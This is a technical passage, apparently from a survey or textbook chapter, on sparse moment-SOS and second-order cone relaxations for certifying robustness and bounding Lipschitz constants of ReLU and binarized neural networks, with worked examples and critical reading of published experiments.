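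The first round of TSSOS can still reduce the block size for a ReLU network. In the eight-layer network with all weights nonzero, the component of the constant 1 contains the 66 variables, their 66 squares and the 464 products of neurons or inputs in adjacent layers. The largest block therefore has side 597 instead of 2,278, and each of the other 1,681 products forms its own block. But the large block contains all the variables, so every product of two variables enters the list, and the second round restores the full matrix.

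### Combining variable cliques with term sparsity

CS-TSSOS first divides the variables into cliques and then builds a monomial graph inside each one. All the variable cliques share one list of monomials, so an edge in one clique can create edges in another. Magron and Wang show this with the polynomial

1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃

at order one. In the clique {x₂, x₃}, the edges between 1 and x₃ and between x₂ and x₃ form one component, and completing it joins 1 to x₂. This puts x₂ on the list. In the next round, an edge therefore joins 1 to x₂ in the clique {x₁, x₂} as well, although the polynomial has no linear term in x₁ or x₂.

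For the eight-layer network at order two, the largest matrices in the first round have the following sides:

| Relaxation | Largest side |
|---|---|
| Dense | 2,278 |
| Whole components (TSSOS) | 597 |
| Layer cliques alone | 153 |
| Layer cliques with whole components | 97 |
| Chordal-TSSOS | 67 |
| Layer cliques with chordal extension | 17 |

The product of any two squares is even, so the squares of all the variables always form a clique with the constant 1. With 66 variables, this clique gives a matrix block of side 67. Layer cliques reduce the side to 17 because only 16 variables occur together.

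Magron and Wang minimized the Rosenbrock function in 100 variables at order two, with a separate ball constraint on each group of 20. Variable cliques alone took 377 seconds and gave a bound of 97.445. Term sparsity alone took 31.3 seconds and the two together took 0.54 seconds, both with a bound of 97.436. With 1,000 variables, the combination took 15.8 seconds on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, while each method alone ran out of memory.

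The loss of accuracy is larger on some problems, such as Max-Cut, where the aim is to divide the nodes of a graph into two group so that the edges between them have the largest total weight. The relaxations give upper bounds on this maximum, so smaller values are better. On a graph with 5,005 nodes, Shor's relaxation gave 4,584, variable cliques at order two gave 4,003, and the first round of CS-TSSOS gave 4,218. CS-TSSOS took 262 seconds, compared with 374 for variable cliques alone. Further rounds would eventually recover the bound of 4,003, because Max-Cut has a sign symmetry and these tests used whole components.

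When CS-TSSOS uses whole connected components as blocks, it reaches the bound of the correlatively sparse hierarchy at each order after finitely many rounds. As the order increases, these bounds converge to the true minimum under the same conditions as that hierarchy. For smaller chordal extensions, Magron and Wang prove only that raising the order or adding a round does not make the bound worse.

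Magron and Wang show that term sparsity does not weaken the order-one relaxation of a quadratic problem, because the objective and constraints use only entries that the graph keeps. ReLU encodings are quadratic, so the first round at order two is at least as good as Shor's relaxation, though the one-neuron problem shows that it may be no better.

Missing matrix entries also make it harder to extract a counterexample, because the rank test requires complete moment matrices. Magron and Wang suggest adding a full order-one moment matrix for each variable clique. If every block of these matrices has rank one, the bound is exact and the solution gives a global minimizer. The added matrices can also tighten the bound, and they are small: a clique containing two layers of eight neurons needs a matrix with only 17 rows.

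Magron and Wang prove that the sparse moment and SOS programs have the same value, but their proof assumes that the feasible set has a nonempty interior, so it does not cover ReLU networks. This is another reason to take the bound from the SOS program.

### Removing whole monomials

Term sparsity removes entries from the matrix but usually keeps its rows. For problems without constraints, we can often remove rows as well. Plot the exponents of each monomial in f as a point, and take the convex hull of these points, which is called the Newton polytope of f. Bruce Reznick proved that if f is a sum of squares, the squared polynomials use only monomials whose exponents lie in half of this polytope. For

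4x₁⁴x₂⁶ + x₁² − x₁x₂² + x₂²,

this leaves five monomials, x₁, x₂, x₁x₂, x₁x₂² and x₁²x₂³, instead of the 21 of degree at most five.

Magron and Wang also give a procedure that can remove more monomials. It first selects each candidate monomial whose product with itself or another candidate occurs in f. It then treats the squares of the selected monomials as if they occurred in f and repeats the selection. For 1 + x + x⁸, the Newton polytope allows 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴, but the first selection keeps only 1, x and x⁴.

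That selection is too small. With these three monomials, x² can come only from x times x. Since x² does not occur in the polynomial, the diagonal entry for x must be zero. The whole row for x is then zero, so these monomials cannot produce the term x. The next selection adds x², so the product of 1 and x² can cancel the square of x, and a decomposition exists. A solver can therefore start with the smallest selection and enlarge it whenever the program is infeasible.

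The Newton polytope argument fails when there are constraints, because high-degree terms in the free sum of squares can cancel with those in the multiples of the constraints. In the one-neuron certificate, 3/4 + 3x/4 − y has degree one, but the squares on the other side have degree up to four. Magron and Wang's procedure still applies if we include the monomials from the constraints. It removes nothing from the one-neuron problem, because all six monomials already occur in the objective or constraints and each is paired with the constant 1.

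## Relaxations between order one and order two

For the image classifier with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the order-one program is manageable, but the order-two program is far too large to store, and layer cliques don't shrink it enough. Most results on networks of realistic width therefore come from relaxations that keep one order-one matrix for all the variables and add a small subset of the order-two conditions. The added conditions hold at every real input, so the bound stays valid and can't get worse.

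### Order-two matrices for pairs of variables

Chen and colleagues built a relaxation of this kind for Lipschitz constants, called the heuristic relaxation (HR-d). For one hidden layer, the problem is to maximize tᵀAᵀdiag(v)c, where x is the input, vⱼ is the slope of neuron j, and t is the auxiliary vector with tᵢ² ≤ 1. The constraint (vⱼ − ½)(Aⱼx + bⱼ) ≥ 0 involves every coordinate of x, so a clique must contain vⱼ and all of x. With 784 inputs, the order-two moment matrix for that clique has 309,291 rows. The products of t and v in the objective make the cliques even larger.

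HR-d adds a variable zⱼ for each pre-activation, with the equation zⱼ = Aⱼx + bⱼ. Each remaining constraint then involves at most two variables, which fall into the pairs {xᵢ, tᵢ} and {vⱼ, zⱼ}. Only the new equations are dense. At d = 2, the relaxation maximizes E[tᵀAᵀdiag(v)c] subject to E[1] = 1 and these conditions:

- The order-one moment matrix in all the variables x, t, v and z is positive semidefinite.
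- For each input i, the order-two moment matrix in {xᵢ, tᵢ} is positive semidefinite, and so are the localizing matrices of 1 − tᵢ² ≥ 0 and of the input range.
- For each neuron j, the order-two moment matrix in {vⱼ, zⱼ} and the localizing matrix of (vⱼ − ½)zⱼ ≥ 0 are positive semidefinite, and E[vⱼ(vⱼ − 1)q] = 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most two in vⱼ and zⱼ.
- For each neuron j, E[zⱼ − Aⱼx − bⱼ] = 0 and E[(zⱼ − Aⱼx − bⱼ)²] = 0.

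The large order-one matrix is necessary because no pair contains the products tᵢvⱼ in the objective or the products of different inputs in the squared equation.

As in the one-neuron problem, requiring the average of (zⱼ − Aⱼx − bⱼ)² to be zero forces E[(zⱼ − Aⱼx − bⱼ)w] to be zero for w = 1 and for every variable w. This single constraint therefore enforces the dense equation throughout the order-one matrix. It also makes that matrix singular, which interior-point solvers handle badly. Substituting Aⱼx + bⱼ for zⱼ in the matrix avoids this and, for the image classifier, reduces the matrix's side length from 2,569 to 2,069.

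The small matrices add little to the size of the program. The image classifier has 784 + 500 = 1,284 pairs of variables, each with a 6 × 6 moment matrix. It also has 2,068 localizing matrices in total, each 3 × 3. Each pair adds nine pseudo-moments of degree three or four, or 11,556 in total, while the order-one matrix in all 2,568 variables already has 3.3 million pseudo-moments. A full order-two matrix would have 3.3 million rows. HR-2 never gives a worse bound than Shor's relaxation, but it took about five times as long on this classifier.

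We can see what a pair contributes by testing the slope constraint with the squares v² and (1 − v)². Since v² = v, the two conditions simplify to

E[vz] ≥ 0 and E[(1 − v)z] ≤ 0.

Order one requires only that E[vz] − E[(1 − v)z] be nonnegative, so a neuron can have slope 0 at a positive pre-activation in one case if another case has slope 1 and a large enough positive pre-activation. Order two on the pair rules this out.

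Chen and colleagues sketch an argument that as d grows, the solutions approach the moments of a distribution that satisfies the dense equations, but this is not true in general. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 1 or −1, let z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and minimize z². The sum of three odd numbers is odd, so the minimum is 1. If each variable is its own group, HR-d gives 0 at every d, because it allows E[xᵢ] = 0, E[xᵢxⱼ] = −½ for i ≠ j, and z = 0. With these values, the order-one matrix is positive semidefinite, the dense equation holds because E[(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²] = 3 − 3 = 0, and each variable alone has a valid distribution. No joint distribution of three ±1 variables has these pairwise averages, but conditions on single variables don't rule them out. The bounds remain sound, but raising d may not close the gap.

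Deeper networks are harder because the objective gains one degree with each layer. With two hidden layers, the objective contains terms tᵢvⱼv′ₖ, where v′ₖ is a slope in the second layer, and no order-one matrix contains E[tᵢvⱼv′ₖ]. Adding a variable for each product vⱼv′ₖ would restore a quadratic objective, but two layers of 100 neurons would need 10,000 such variables. Chen and colleagues instead add a 3 × 3 matrix for each cubic term, with rows indexed by 1, tᵢ and vⱼv′ₖ. A network with 40 inputs and layers of 40 and 10 neurons needs 16,000 of these matrices, and one with 784 inputs and two layers of 500 needs 196 million. They also propose a variant with one larger matrix for each second-layer neuron, which reduces the count for the wider network to 500 matrices, each 1,285 × 1,285.

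The program as printed puts no upper limit on E[vⱼ²v′ₖ²], the last diagonal entry of the 3 × 3 matrix, so E[tᵢvⱼv′ₖ] can grow without bound. Slopes are 0 or 1, so E[vⱼ²v′ₖ²] = E[vⱼv′ₖ], and adding this constraint bounds E[tᵢvⱼv′ₖ]. The finite bounds in the paper suggest that the software does something similar. Even with this constraint, the small matrices give loose bounds. If E[t] = 0, E[t²] = 1 and the two neurons are on together 10% of the time, the matrix allows E[tvv′] to be 0.3, although the true maximum is 0.1.

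### The sublevel hierarchy

*A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose the groups, which HR-d fixes in advance. Its relaxation keeps all the order-d conditions and adds order-(d + 1) moment and localizing matrices for selected subsets of variables. The level l is the number of variables in each subset, and the depth q is the number of subsets. Level zero gives the order-d relaxation, and a single subset containing all the variables gives the order-(d + 1) relaxation. If the problem has correlative sparsity, the subsets come from inside its cliques, but the method also applies to dense problems.

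In SOS terms, the certificate may use any sum of squares of degree 2d, plus squares of higher degree that each involve only the variables of one subset. In the example with three variables equal to ±1, choosing the subset {x₁, x₂, x₃} closes the gap. Let S = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃. When each xᵢ² is 1, S + 1 equals 0 or 4, so

S + 1 = ¼(S + 1)².

This square has degree four and proves E[S] ≥ −1, so E[z²] = 3 + 2E[S] ≥ 1. Considering these variables only in pairs would not prove this bound, because each pair has an actual probability distribution under which the average product is −½.

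The table shows the choices at d = 1 inside a clique of two layers of eight neurons.

| Level | Side of each order-two matrix | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 120 |
| 4 | 15 | 1,820 |
| 8 | 45 | 12,870 |
| 16 | 153 | 1 |

Using every subset saves no pseudo-moments once the level reaches four. A monomial of degree four has at most four variables, so the subsets at that level contain all 4,845 pseudo-moments of the clique's full order-two program. Using only sixteen subsets of four variables adds at most 880 pseudo-moments to the order-one program. When the depth is limited, raising the level is guaranteed not to worsen the bound only if the new subsets contain the old ones.

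Several earlier methods are special cases of the sublevel hierarchy, including a method for electrical power networks that applies order two to cliques below a size threshold and order one to the rest, a similar partial relaxation for Max-Cut, and HR-d. Chen and colleagues tested the hierarchy at d = 1 on neural networks, both for certifying robustness and for bounding Lipschitz constants, on problems where full order two was intractable. They report bounds that improve on Shor's relaxation and are much closer to the best known values.

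### Products of known bounds in binarized networks

We can also write individual order-two conditions as quadratic constraints and add them to the order-one program, which requires no new matrices. Yang and colleagues do this for binarized networks, where the order-one relaxation alone can be worse than a linear program.

Consider a neuron y = sign(s) with s = w·a + b, where a holds the n outputs of the previous layer that have nonzero weights, each weight is 1 or −1, and |b| < n. The linear program uses −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and the inequalities

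(n + b)(y + 1) − 2s ≥ 0 and (n − b)(1 − y) + 2s ≥ 0.

Both inequalities hold at every true state of the neuron. For example, the left inequality reduces to s ≤ n + b when y = 1 and to s ≤ 0 when y = −1.

Yang and colleagues take the left side of the first inequality as the objective f, so the linear program's bound on f is at least 0. The plain order-one relaxation imposes only E[ys] ≥ 0 and E[y²] = 1 on the neuron. Let a always equal w, so that s = n + b and the neuron should always output 1, but let y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The errors cancel in the average, as they did in the two-neuron ReLU network, so E[ys] = 0 and the conditions hold. But E[f] = (n + b) − 2(n + b) = −(n + b), which is negative.

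The published proof specifies only the part of the moment matrix for this neuron and its inputs, and the earlier layers may not be able to produce a = w, even in the relaxation. Suppose that two neurons in the previous layer have the same weights but biases −0.5 and 0.5. If the one with bias −0.5 outputs 1, the other can't output −1. We can repair the argument for any last-layer neuron that really takes both signs. Combine two runs of the network, one with s > 0 and one with s < 0, weighted so that s has a small positive mean μ and variance σ². Keep all the other neurons at their true values and replace y by

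y = (−σ² + μ(s − μ)) / (σ√(σ² + μ²)).

This gives E[y²] = 1 and E[ys] = 0, so the order-one conditions hold. It also gives E[y] ≤ −1 + μ²/(2σ²), so E[f] ≤ (n + b)μ²/(2σ²) − 2μ. The right-hand side is negative for small enough μ, so the order-one bound on f is below the linear program's.

To remove this weakness, Yang and colleagues replace ys ≥ 0 by two constraints,

(y + 1)s ≥ 0 and (y − 1)s ≥ 0,

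and add two redundant ones, which they call tautologies:

(1 + y)(n − w·a) ≥ 0 and (1 − y)(n + w·a) ≥ 0.

Each tautology is a product of two known bounds, one on y and one on w·a. Adding the constraints in matching pairs cancels the products of y and a:

(y − 1)s + (1 + y)(n − w·a) = (n + b)(y + 1) − 2s,
(y + 1)s + (1 − y)(n + w·a) = (n − b)(1 − y) + 2s.

The right sides are the linear program's inequalities. The bounds on y follow from y² = 1, and the input box follows from its quadratic form. So the averages in any solution of the tightened order-one program satisfy all the constraints of the linear program. The tightened bound is therefore at least as good as the linear program's for every affine objective. It is also at least as good as the plain order-one bound, because ys is half the sum of (y + 1)s and (y − 1)s.

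Splitting ys ≥ 0 is not enough without the tautologies. For a neuron with no bias, the plain order-one relaxation allows E[f] = −n. The split constraints still allow about −0.414n, and adding the tautologies raises the minimum to 0.

All four constraints are particular terms of the order-two relaxation. Using y² = 1, we have

(y − 1)s = ½(1 − y)²·ys and (y + 1)s = ½(1 + y)²·ys,

so they come from the localizing matrix of ys ≥ 0. If the entries of a are also ±1, then

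(1 + y)(n − w·a) = ¼ Σₖ ((1 + y)(1 − wₖaₖ))²,

which comes from the order-two moment matrix, and the other tautology has a similar form. For the first hidden layer, whose inputs are continuous, the localizing matrices of the input box supply the missing terms. Full order two therefore also matches or beats the linear program, but the tightened order-one program achieves this with four quadratic constraints per neuron. These constraints multiply only the pairs of variables that ys already multiplies, so the cliques don't grow. On a random network with 500 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, the lower bound rose from −78.6 to −27.2, whereas the linear program gave −77.9.

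The same idea can tighten ReLU relaxations. In the two-neuron network, the product of y₁ − x₁ − x₂ and 1 + x₂ should be nonnegative because both factors are, but its average is −0.293 in the moment matrix that attains the bound of 2.414. No other matrix attains that bound, so requiring the product to be nonnegative lowers the bound on y₁ + y₂. Because the inputs here are not binary, order two does not contain the product as a single term. Putinar's form leaves out products of two inequalities.

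### Second-order cones instead of semidefinite matrices

If even the order-one matrix requires too much computation, a verifier can replace the semidefinite condition with a weaker one. Amir Ali Ahmadi and Anirudha Majumdar proposed two such replacements for SOS programs. DSOS requires each Gram matrix to be diagonally dominant, which gives a linear program. A matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. SDSOS allows any sum of positive semidefinite matrices that are each zero outside a 2 × 2 block. Such sums are the scaled diagonally dominant matrices that Magron and Wang compare with term sparsity.

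A 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q is positive semidefinite exactly when

√((2q)² + (p − r)²) ≤ p + r.

SDSOS uses second-order cone constraints, which solvers handle much faster than a large semidefinite constraint. In the moment program, SDSOS requires only that every 2 × 2 principal submatrix of the moment matrix be positive semidefinite.

This can make the bound much looser. In the one-neuron problem of minimizing 3x/4 − y with x between −1 and 3, the 2 × 2 blocks give E[y]² ≤ E[y²] and E[xy]² ≤ E[x²]E[y²]. Since E[xy] = E[y²], the second inequality gives E[y²] ≤ E[x²], and the bounds on x then give E[y] ≤ √(2E[x] + 3). Minimizing 3E[x]/4 − √(2E[x] + 3) gives −43/24, or about −1.79. The full order-one matrix gives −7/8, and the triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum, −3/4. Second-order cones are therefore more useful as an addition to the triangle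 relaxation than as a replacement for it.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, take this approach. They start from the triangles and add variables for selected products of two inputs, two neurons, or an input and a neuron. For the product of x in [l, u] and y in [0, U], they impose the McCormick inequalities, which state that

(x − l)y, (u − x)y, (x − l)(U − y) and (u − x)(U − y)

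are all nonnegative. These are again products of known bounds. A 2 × 2 block links each product to the squares of its factors. The ReLU equation y² = yz then expresses the square of a neuron's output as a weighted sum of its products with its inputs, plus a bias term. An interval, called the residual, covers the products that the program leaves out. With fixed variable bounds, selecting more products can't worsen the margin bound. That bound lies between those of the triangle relaxation and a semidefinite program with the same linear constraints.

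In the two-neuron network, selecting every product lowers the triangle bound on y₁ + y₂ from 3 to 2√2, or about 2.83. By symmetry, some optimal solution has x₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₂. The McCormick inequalities then give x₁y₁ ≤ y₁ and x₂y₁ ≤ 2 − y₁, so y₁² = x₁y₁ + x₂y₁ ≤ 2. If the correct class has a constant score of 2.5, the margin bound is about −0.33, compared with −0.5 for the triangles and 0.086 for the order-one semidefinite program. If we leave out the products with x₂, the residual lets each of them reach 2, and the condition becomes y₁² ≤ y₁ + 2. Since y₁ = 1.5 satisfies this, the bound returns to 3.

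The same difficulty arises in wide layers. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, and let R be the sum, over the inputs whose products we leave out, of the largest nonnegative amount each can contribute to z. If R ≥ |l| for every neuron that can switch, the selected products don't improve the triangle bound. To prove this, take any point allowed by the triangles and give every selected product and square its exact value. The only constraint that could fail is the upper bound on the residual, which holds if y(y − z) ≤ (u − y)R. The triangle gives y − z ≤ |l|(u − y)/u, and y is at most u, so y(y − z) ≤ |l|(u − y). The constraint therefore holds when R ≥ |l|.

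For each hidden layer, Maleki and colleagues select at most 16 input–neuron products, 8 products of neurons and 8 products of inputs. In deeper layers, they treat the previous layer as the input. They choose the products separately for each image and rival class, favoring neurons with wide ranges and a large influence on the margin. A network with 784 inputs and 500 neurons has 392,000 input–neuron products, so R includes almost all of each neuron's positively weighted pixels and should exceed |l| for many neurons.

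The reported gains are nevertheless large. On a digit network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and ε = 0.1, the linear verifier certified 12.3% of the images, the second-order cone verifier 52.3%, and the semidefinite verifier 86.2%. An attack left 90% of the images correctly classified. All these percentages are multiples of 1/130, so the test set was probably small. Given the argument above, the selected products may not account for most of the improvement over the linear verifier. One possible explanation is that the linear verifier, which runs in different software, only approximates the triangle relaxation's bound, while the second-order cone program solves the relaxation to optimality.

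The second-order cone verifier took 0.31 minutes per image and the semidefinite one took 329. Maleki and colleagues therefore try the linear program first for each rival class, then the second-order cone program, and the semidefinite program only if both fail. This combination certified the same 86.2% of images and took 71 minutes per image, or 45 with a faster semidefinite stage.

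## Experiments on Lipschitz constants

HR-2 was designed to bound Lipschitz constants, and an upper bound can certify robustness indirectly. Suppose the margin over a rival class at an image x̄ is M, and L is an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant over the box of radius ε around x̄. Within the box, the margin can't fall by more than εL, so the image is robust against that rival if M > εL. A lower bound on the constant, such as the largest gradient norm among many sampled inputs, can't certify robustness, but it limits how much the upper bound could be improved.

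A value of L computed for a large box applies to every image whose own box lies inside it, so we can reuse it, whereas a bound on the margin applies to only one image. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and each pair needs only one constant because swapping the two classes just changes the sign of the margin. A verifier can therefore cover a whole test set by solving 45 programs, though a constant valid over the large box is usually larger than one valid near a particular image.

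### The chain rule at a kink

For two hidden layers, the polynomial problem is to maximize

tᵀA₁ᵀdiag(v₁)A₂ᵀdiag(v₂)c,

where Aₖ and vₖ hold the weights and slopes of hidden layer k, and c and t are the same as for one hidden layer. This formula comes from the chain rule, which can fail for functions with kinks. Chen and colleagues give the example of max(x, x), which equals x. The gradient of max(a, b) is undefined when a = b, and a program might set it to zero there. The chain rule then gives a slope of 0 at every x, although the true slope is 1.

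ReLU networks avoid this failure because each kink depends on a single number, the neuron's pre-activation z. On the straight line between two inputs, isolated points where z is zero don't affect the total change in the score. If z stays at zero for a stretch, the slope times the change in z is zero whatever slope we choose, which is correct because the neuron's output is constant there too. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the chain-rule gradients along the line add up to the exact change in the score. The largest of these gradients therefore bounds the change if the whole line lies in the input set, which is why the proof requires the set to be convex.

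### Linear programs from products of bounds

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduced LiPopt, which leaves out the pre-activations and requires only that each slope lie between 0 and 1. The paper's theorem assumes a differentiable activation function, which excludes the ReLU. But the argument above allows any slope between 0 and 1 at the kink, so the bound is valid for ReLU networks too.

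LiPopt also replaces sums of squares with Jean-Louis Krivine's certificate. After rescaling, every variable xⱼ lies between 0 and 1. To prove that λ is an upper bound on the objective p, LiPopt writes λ − p as a combination, with nonnegative coefficients, of products of the factors xⱼ and 1 − xⱼ. Finding the coefficients for products of degree at most k is a linear program.

For the sum y₁ + y₂ in the two-neuron network, the objective is t₁(v₁ + v₂) + t₂(v₁ − v₂). If we leave t between −1 and 1, the factors for t are 1 + t and 1 − t, and a certificate of degree two is

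2 − t₁(v₁ + v₂) − t₂(v₁ − v₂) = v₁(1 − t₁) + (1 − v₁)(1 + t₂)
 + v₂(1 − t₁) + (1 − v₂)(1 − t₂).

The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 2. With a constant score of 2.5 for the correct class, the margin at the center of the box is 2.5. The box has radius 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. This bound is the exact minimum, while the order-one relaxation of the margin gave only 0.086. The bound is exact because y₁ + y₂ rises at its steepest rate all the way from the center to the edge of the box, which is unusual.

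The semidefinite bounds on this Lipschitz constant are worse, with Shor's relaxation and HR-2 both giving 1 + √2, or about 2.414. One solution that attains this value has x₁ = t₁ = 1, x₂ = t₂ with E[t₂] = 0 and E[t₂²] = 1, and slopes that satisfy 2v₁ − 1 = (1 + t₂)/√2 and 2v₂ − 1 = (1 − t₂)/√2.

In dense networks, the linear programs have a serious weakness. At degree two, they constrain each product vⱼtᵢ only through the ranges of its two factors. The values E[vⱼ] = 1/2, E[tᵢ] = 0 and E[vⱼtᵢ] = ±1/2 are therefore feasible, with the sign chosen separately for each product. For one hidden layer with weight matrix A, this makes the bound at least half the sum of |cⱼAⱼᵢ| over all inputs and neurons, however much the positive and negative weights cancel. At degree three, the values ±1/4 are still feasible, so the bound is at least a quarter of the sum.

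The objective is linear in each variable separately, so its maximum occurs at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1. Replacing the range 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 by v(v − 1) = 0 therefore doesn't change the maximum. The encoding by Chen and colleagues can lower the maximum only by linking each slope to its pre-activation.

### Sparse weights and LiPopt's results

For 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the linear program has about 1.6 million products at degree two and about 920 million at degree three. Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers with cliques. Each clique contains one neuron of the last hidden layer and all the earlier variables that reach it through nonzero weights. If every weight is nonzero, the cliques differ only in that last neuron. But in a convolutional network with a fixed number of channels, the clique size grows only as the cube of the depth. The cliques of a pruned network may lack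 the running intersection property, and without it the bounds may not converge to the maximum.

Latorre and colleagues first tested LiPopt on random networks with one or two hidden layers, averaging over ten networks for each width and sparsity. At the lowest possible degree, which is one more than the number of hidden layers, LiPopt was competitive with Shor's relaxation. One degree higher, it gave better bounds in every configuration. LiPopt's running time depended heavily on the sparsity of the weights, while the running time of Shor's relaxation depended only on the size of the network.

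They also trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. The bounds for the score of one digit were as follows.

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Sampling (lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree four | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree three | 94.6 |
| Shor's relaxation | 98.8 |
| Product of the layers' own constants | 691.5 |

The degree-four bound is at most 5% above the true constant. But the test covers one network and one score, and heavy pruning suits LiPopt particularly well.

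### HR-2 on random networks

Chen and colleagues compared HR-2 with LiPopt on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Their main random networks have 80 inputs and one hidden layer of 80 neurons, with the nonzero weights in a band around the diagonal of the weight matrix. A number s sets the width of the band. The table gives upper bounds on the global Lipschitz constant and solver times for a single random network at each s.

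| s | HR-2 | LiPopt, degree three | LiPopt, degree four | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.45 (3.1 s) | 1.55 (2.4 s) | 1.43 (128 s) | 1.05 |
| 40 | 2.05 (7.8 s) | 2.86 (10.4 s) | out of memory | 1.56 |
| 60 | 2.41 (8.6 s) | 3.85 (21.0 s) | out of memory | 1.65 |
| 80 | 2.68 (9.8 s) | 4.68 (71.5 s) | out of memory | 1.86 |

In the tests on smaller networks, s runs up to twice the number of neurons, so s = 80 probably leaves about a quarter of these weights at zero. At that density, the HR-2 bound is 1.44 times the sampled lower bound, and LiPopt's is 2.5 times. The weakness of the linear programs explains much of this difference. With the weight distribution that Latorre and colleagues describe, a quarter of the sum of |cⱼAⱼᵢ| averages about 3.7 at s = 80, so no degree-three certificate could come close to 2.68.

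Averages over ten random networks show the same trend, with LiPopt slightly ahead at the lowest densities and HR-2 ahead at higher ones. But these global tests are of little help in judging the order-two conditions, because Shor's relaxation gives almost the same bounds in less time. Chen and colleagues attribute the similar bounds to the small size of the networks.

A random square weight matrix is almost always invertible, so any choice of pre-activations comes from some input, and linking the slopes to the inputs excludes nothing. The same holds for the relaxations. Given any solution of Shor's relaxation for t and v, we can set each pre-activation to a large multiple of 2v − 1 and solve for the inputs. If the input box is large enough, the result satisfies all the extra conditions of HR-2. The global comparison is therefore mainly between linear and semidefinite certificates for the same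 problem.

On small input boxes of radius 0.1, HR-2 gave strictly tighter bounds than Shor's relaxation for s above 40, but took about five times as long.

The evidence for deeper networks is weaker. For 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, Chen and colleagues' main table reports HR-1, a version that reduces computation by using order-one conditions plus the small matrices for cubic terms. At s = 80, HR-1 gave an upper bound of 2.05 in 174 seconds, compared with 3.57 in 6 seconds for LiPopt at degree three. The sampled lower bound was 0.62, less than a third of the HR-1 bound. Poor sampling can't explain the whole gap. At s = 40, LiPopt at degree four proved an upper bound of 0.85 in almost eight hours, while HR-1 gave 1.16, so HR-1 was at least 36% too high.

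### The trained digit network

The largest test uses a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. The bounds are for the score of one class.

| | HR-2 | Shor | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global bound | 14.56 | 17.85 | 9.69 |
| Global solver time | 12,246 s | 2,869 s | |
| Local bound, radius 0.1 | 12.70 | 16.07 | 8.20 |
| Local solver time | 20,596 s | 4,217 s | |

HR-2 lowers the global bound by 18% and the local bound by 21%, and takes 4.3 and 4.9 times as long, respectively. This is the clearest evidence that order-two conditions on pairs of variables help on a realistic network. But it comes from one network, one score and one local box, and the HR-2 bounds are still about 50% above the sampled values.

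For numerical reasons, Chen and colleagues restrict each input to the range from −10 to 10, so the "global" bound of 14.56 is proven only on that box. If the 500 weight vectors are linearly independent, HR-2 and Shor's relaxation would give the same bound on a large enough box. The gap between their bounds suggests that this box is small enough to restrict which neurons can be on together.

LiPopt at degree three ran out of memory on this network. Even with its cliques, the linear program has about 1.9 billion products. Degree two needs only about 2.8 million and is enough for one hidden layer, but the comparison omits it. The degree-two bound might have been loose, since it can't fall below half the sum of |cⱼAⱼᵢ|.

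### Certified inputs

Chen and colleagues then used the constants to certify inputs. For the digit network, they bounded the Lipschitz constants of all 45 score differences over the box of radius 2 around the zero image, which contains every image and its perturbations. The bounds range from 7.36 to 10.23. An image is therefore certified at radius 0.1 if its highest score exceeds each other score by a margin of between 0.74 and 1.02, depending on the pair of classes.

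| Radius | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified test images | 98.80% | 95.16% | 90.18% | 83.01% | 67.63% |

At radius 0.1, an earlier method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang certified 65% of images. Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to their exact encoding of the ReLU derivative, but HR-2 also adds order-two conditions, and the test does not separate the two effects. The network is also well suited to this kind of certificate, because Raghunathan and colleagues trained it to keep their own semidefinite bound small. Certification requires only that the predicted label stay the same, so the percentages may include some misclassified images.

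The paper gives no solver time for the 45 programs. If each took as long as the HR-2 runs in the previous table, the whole set would take 6 to 11 days on one machine, or about one to one and a half minutes per image when spread over 10,000 test images.

In a second test, a network with 80 inputs and 80 neurons separates points near a sphere of radius 1 from points near a sphere of radius 2. HR-2 certified 87.5% of a million random points at radius 0.01, compared with 69.0% for LiPopt. At radius 0.05, HR-2 certified 37.2% and LiPopt certified none. Chen and colleagues drew these points from the whole box between −2.9 and 2.9, where a typical point is about 15 from the origin. The percentages therefore compare the two bounds but don't measure robustness on data like the training set.

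### Lipschitz estimation since 2020

Later methods handle much larger networks, mostly without higher-order moment relaxations. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) passes linear bounds backward through the gradient computation and, if time allows, splits neurons into on and off cases. On a three-layer digit-classification network, the average local bound over 100 test images was 688 after 5 seconds and 397 after 52 seconds with splitting, compared with 3,257 for the product of the layer norms.

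The same method handles convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two collections of color images. But on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average bound is about 1.05 million. Such a bound allows a change of 1/255 in every input value to change a score by more than 4,000, so it is too loose to certify robustness. Shi and colleagues don't compare their method with HR-2.

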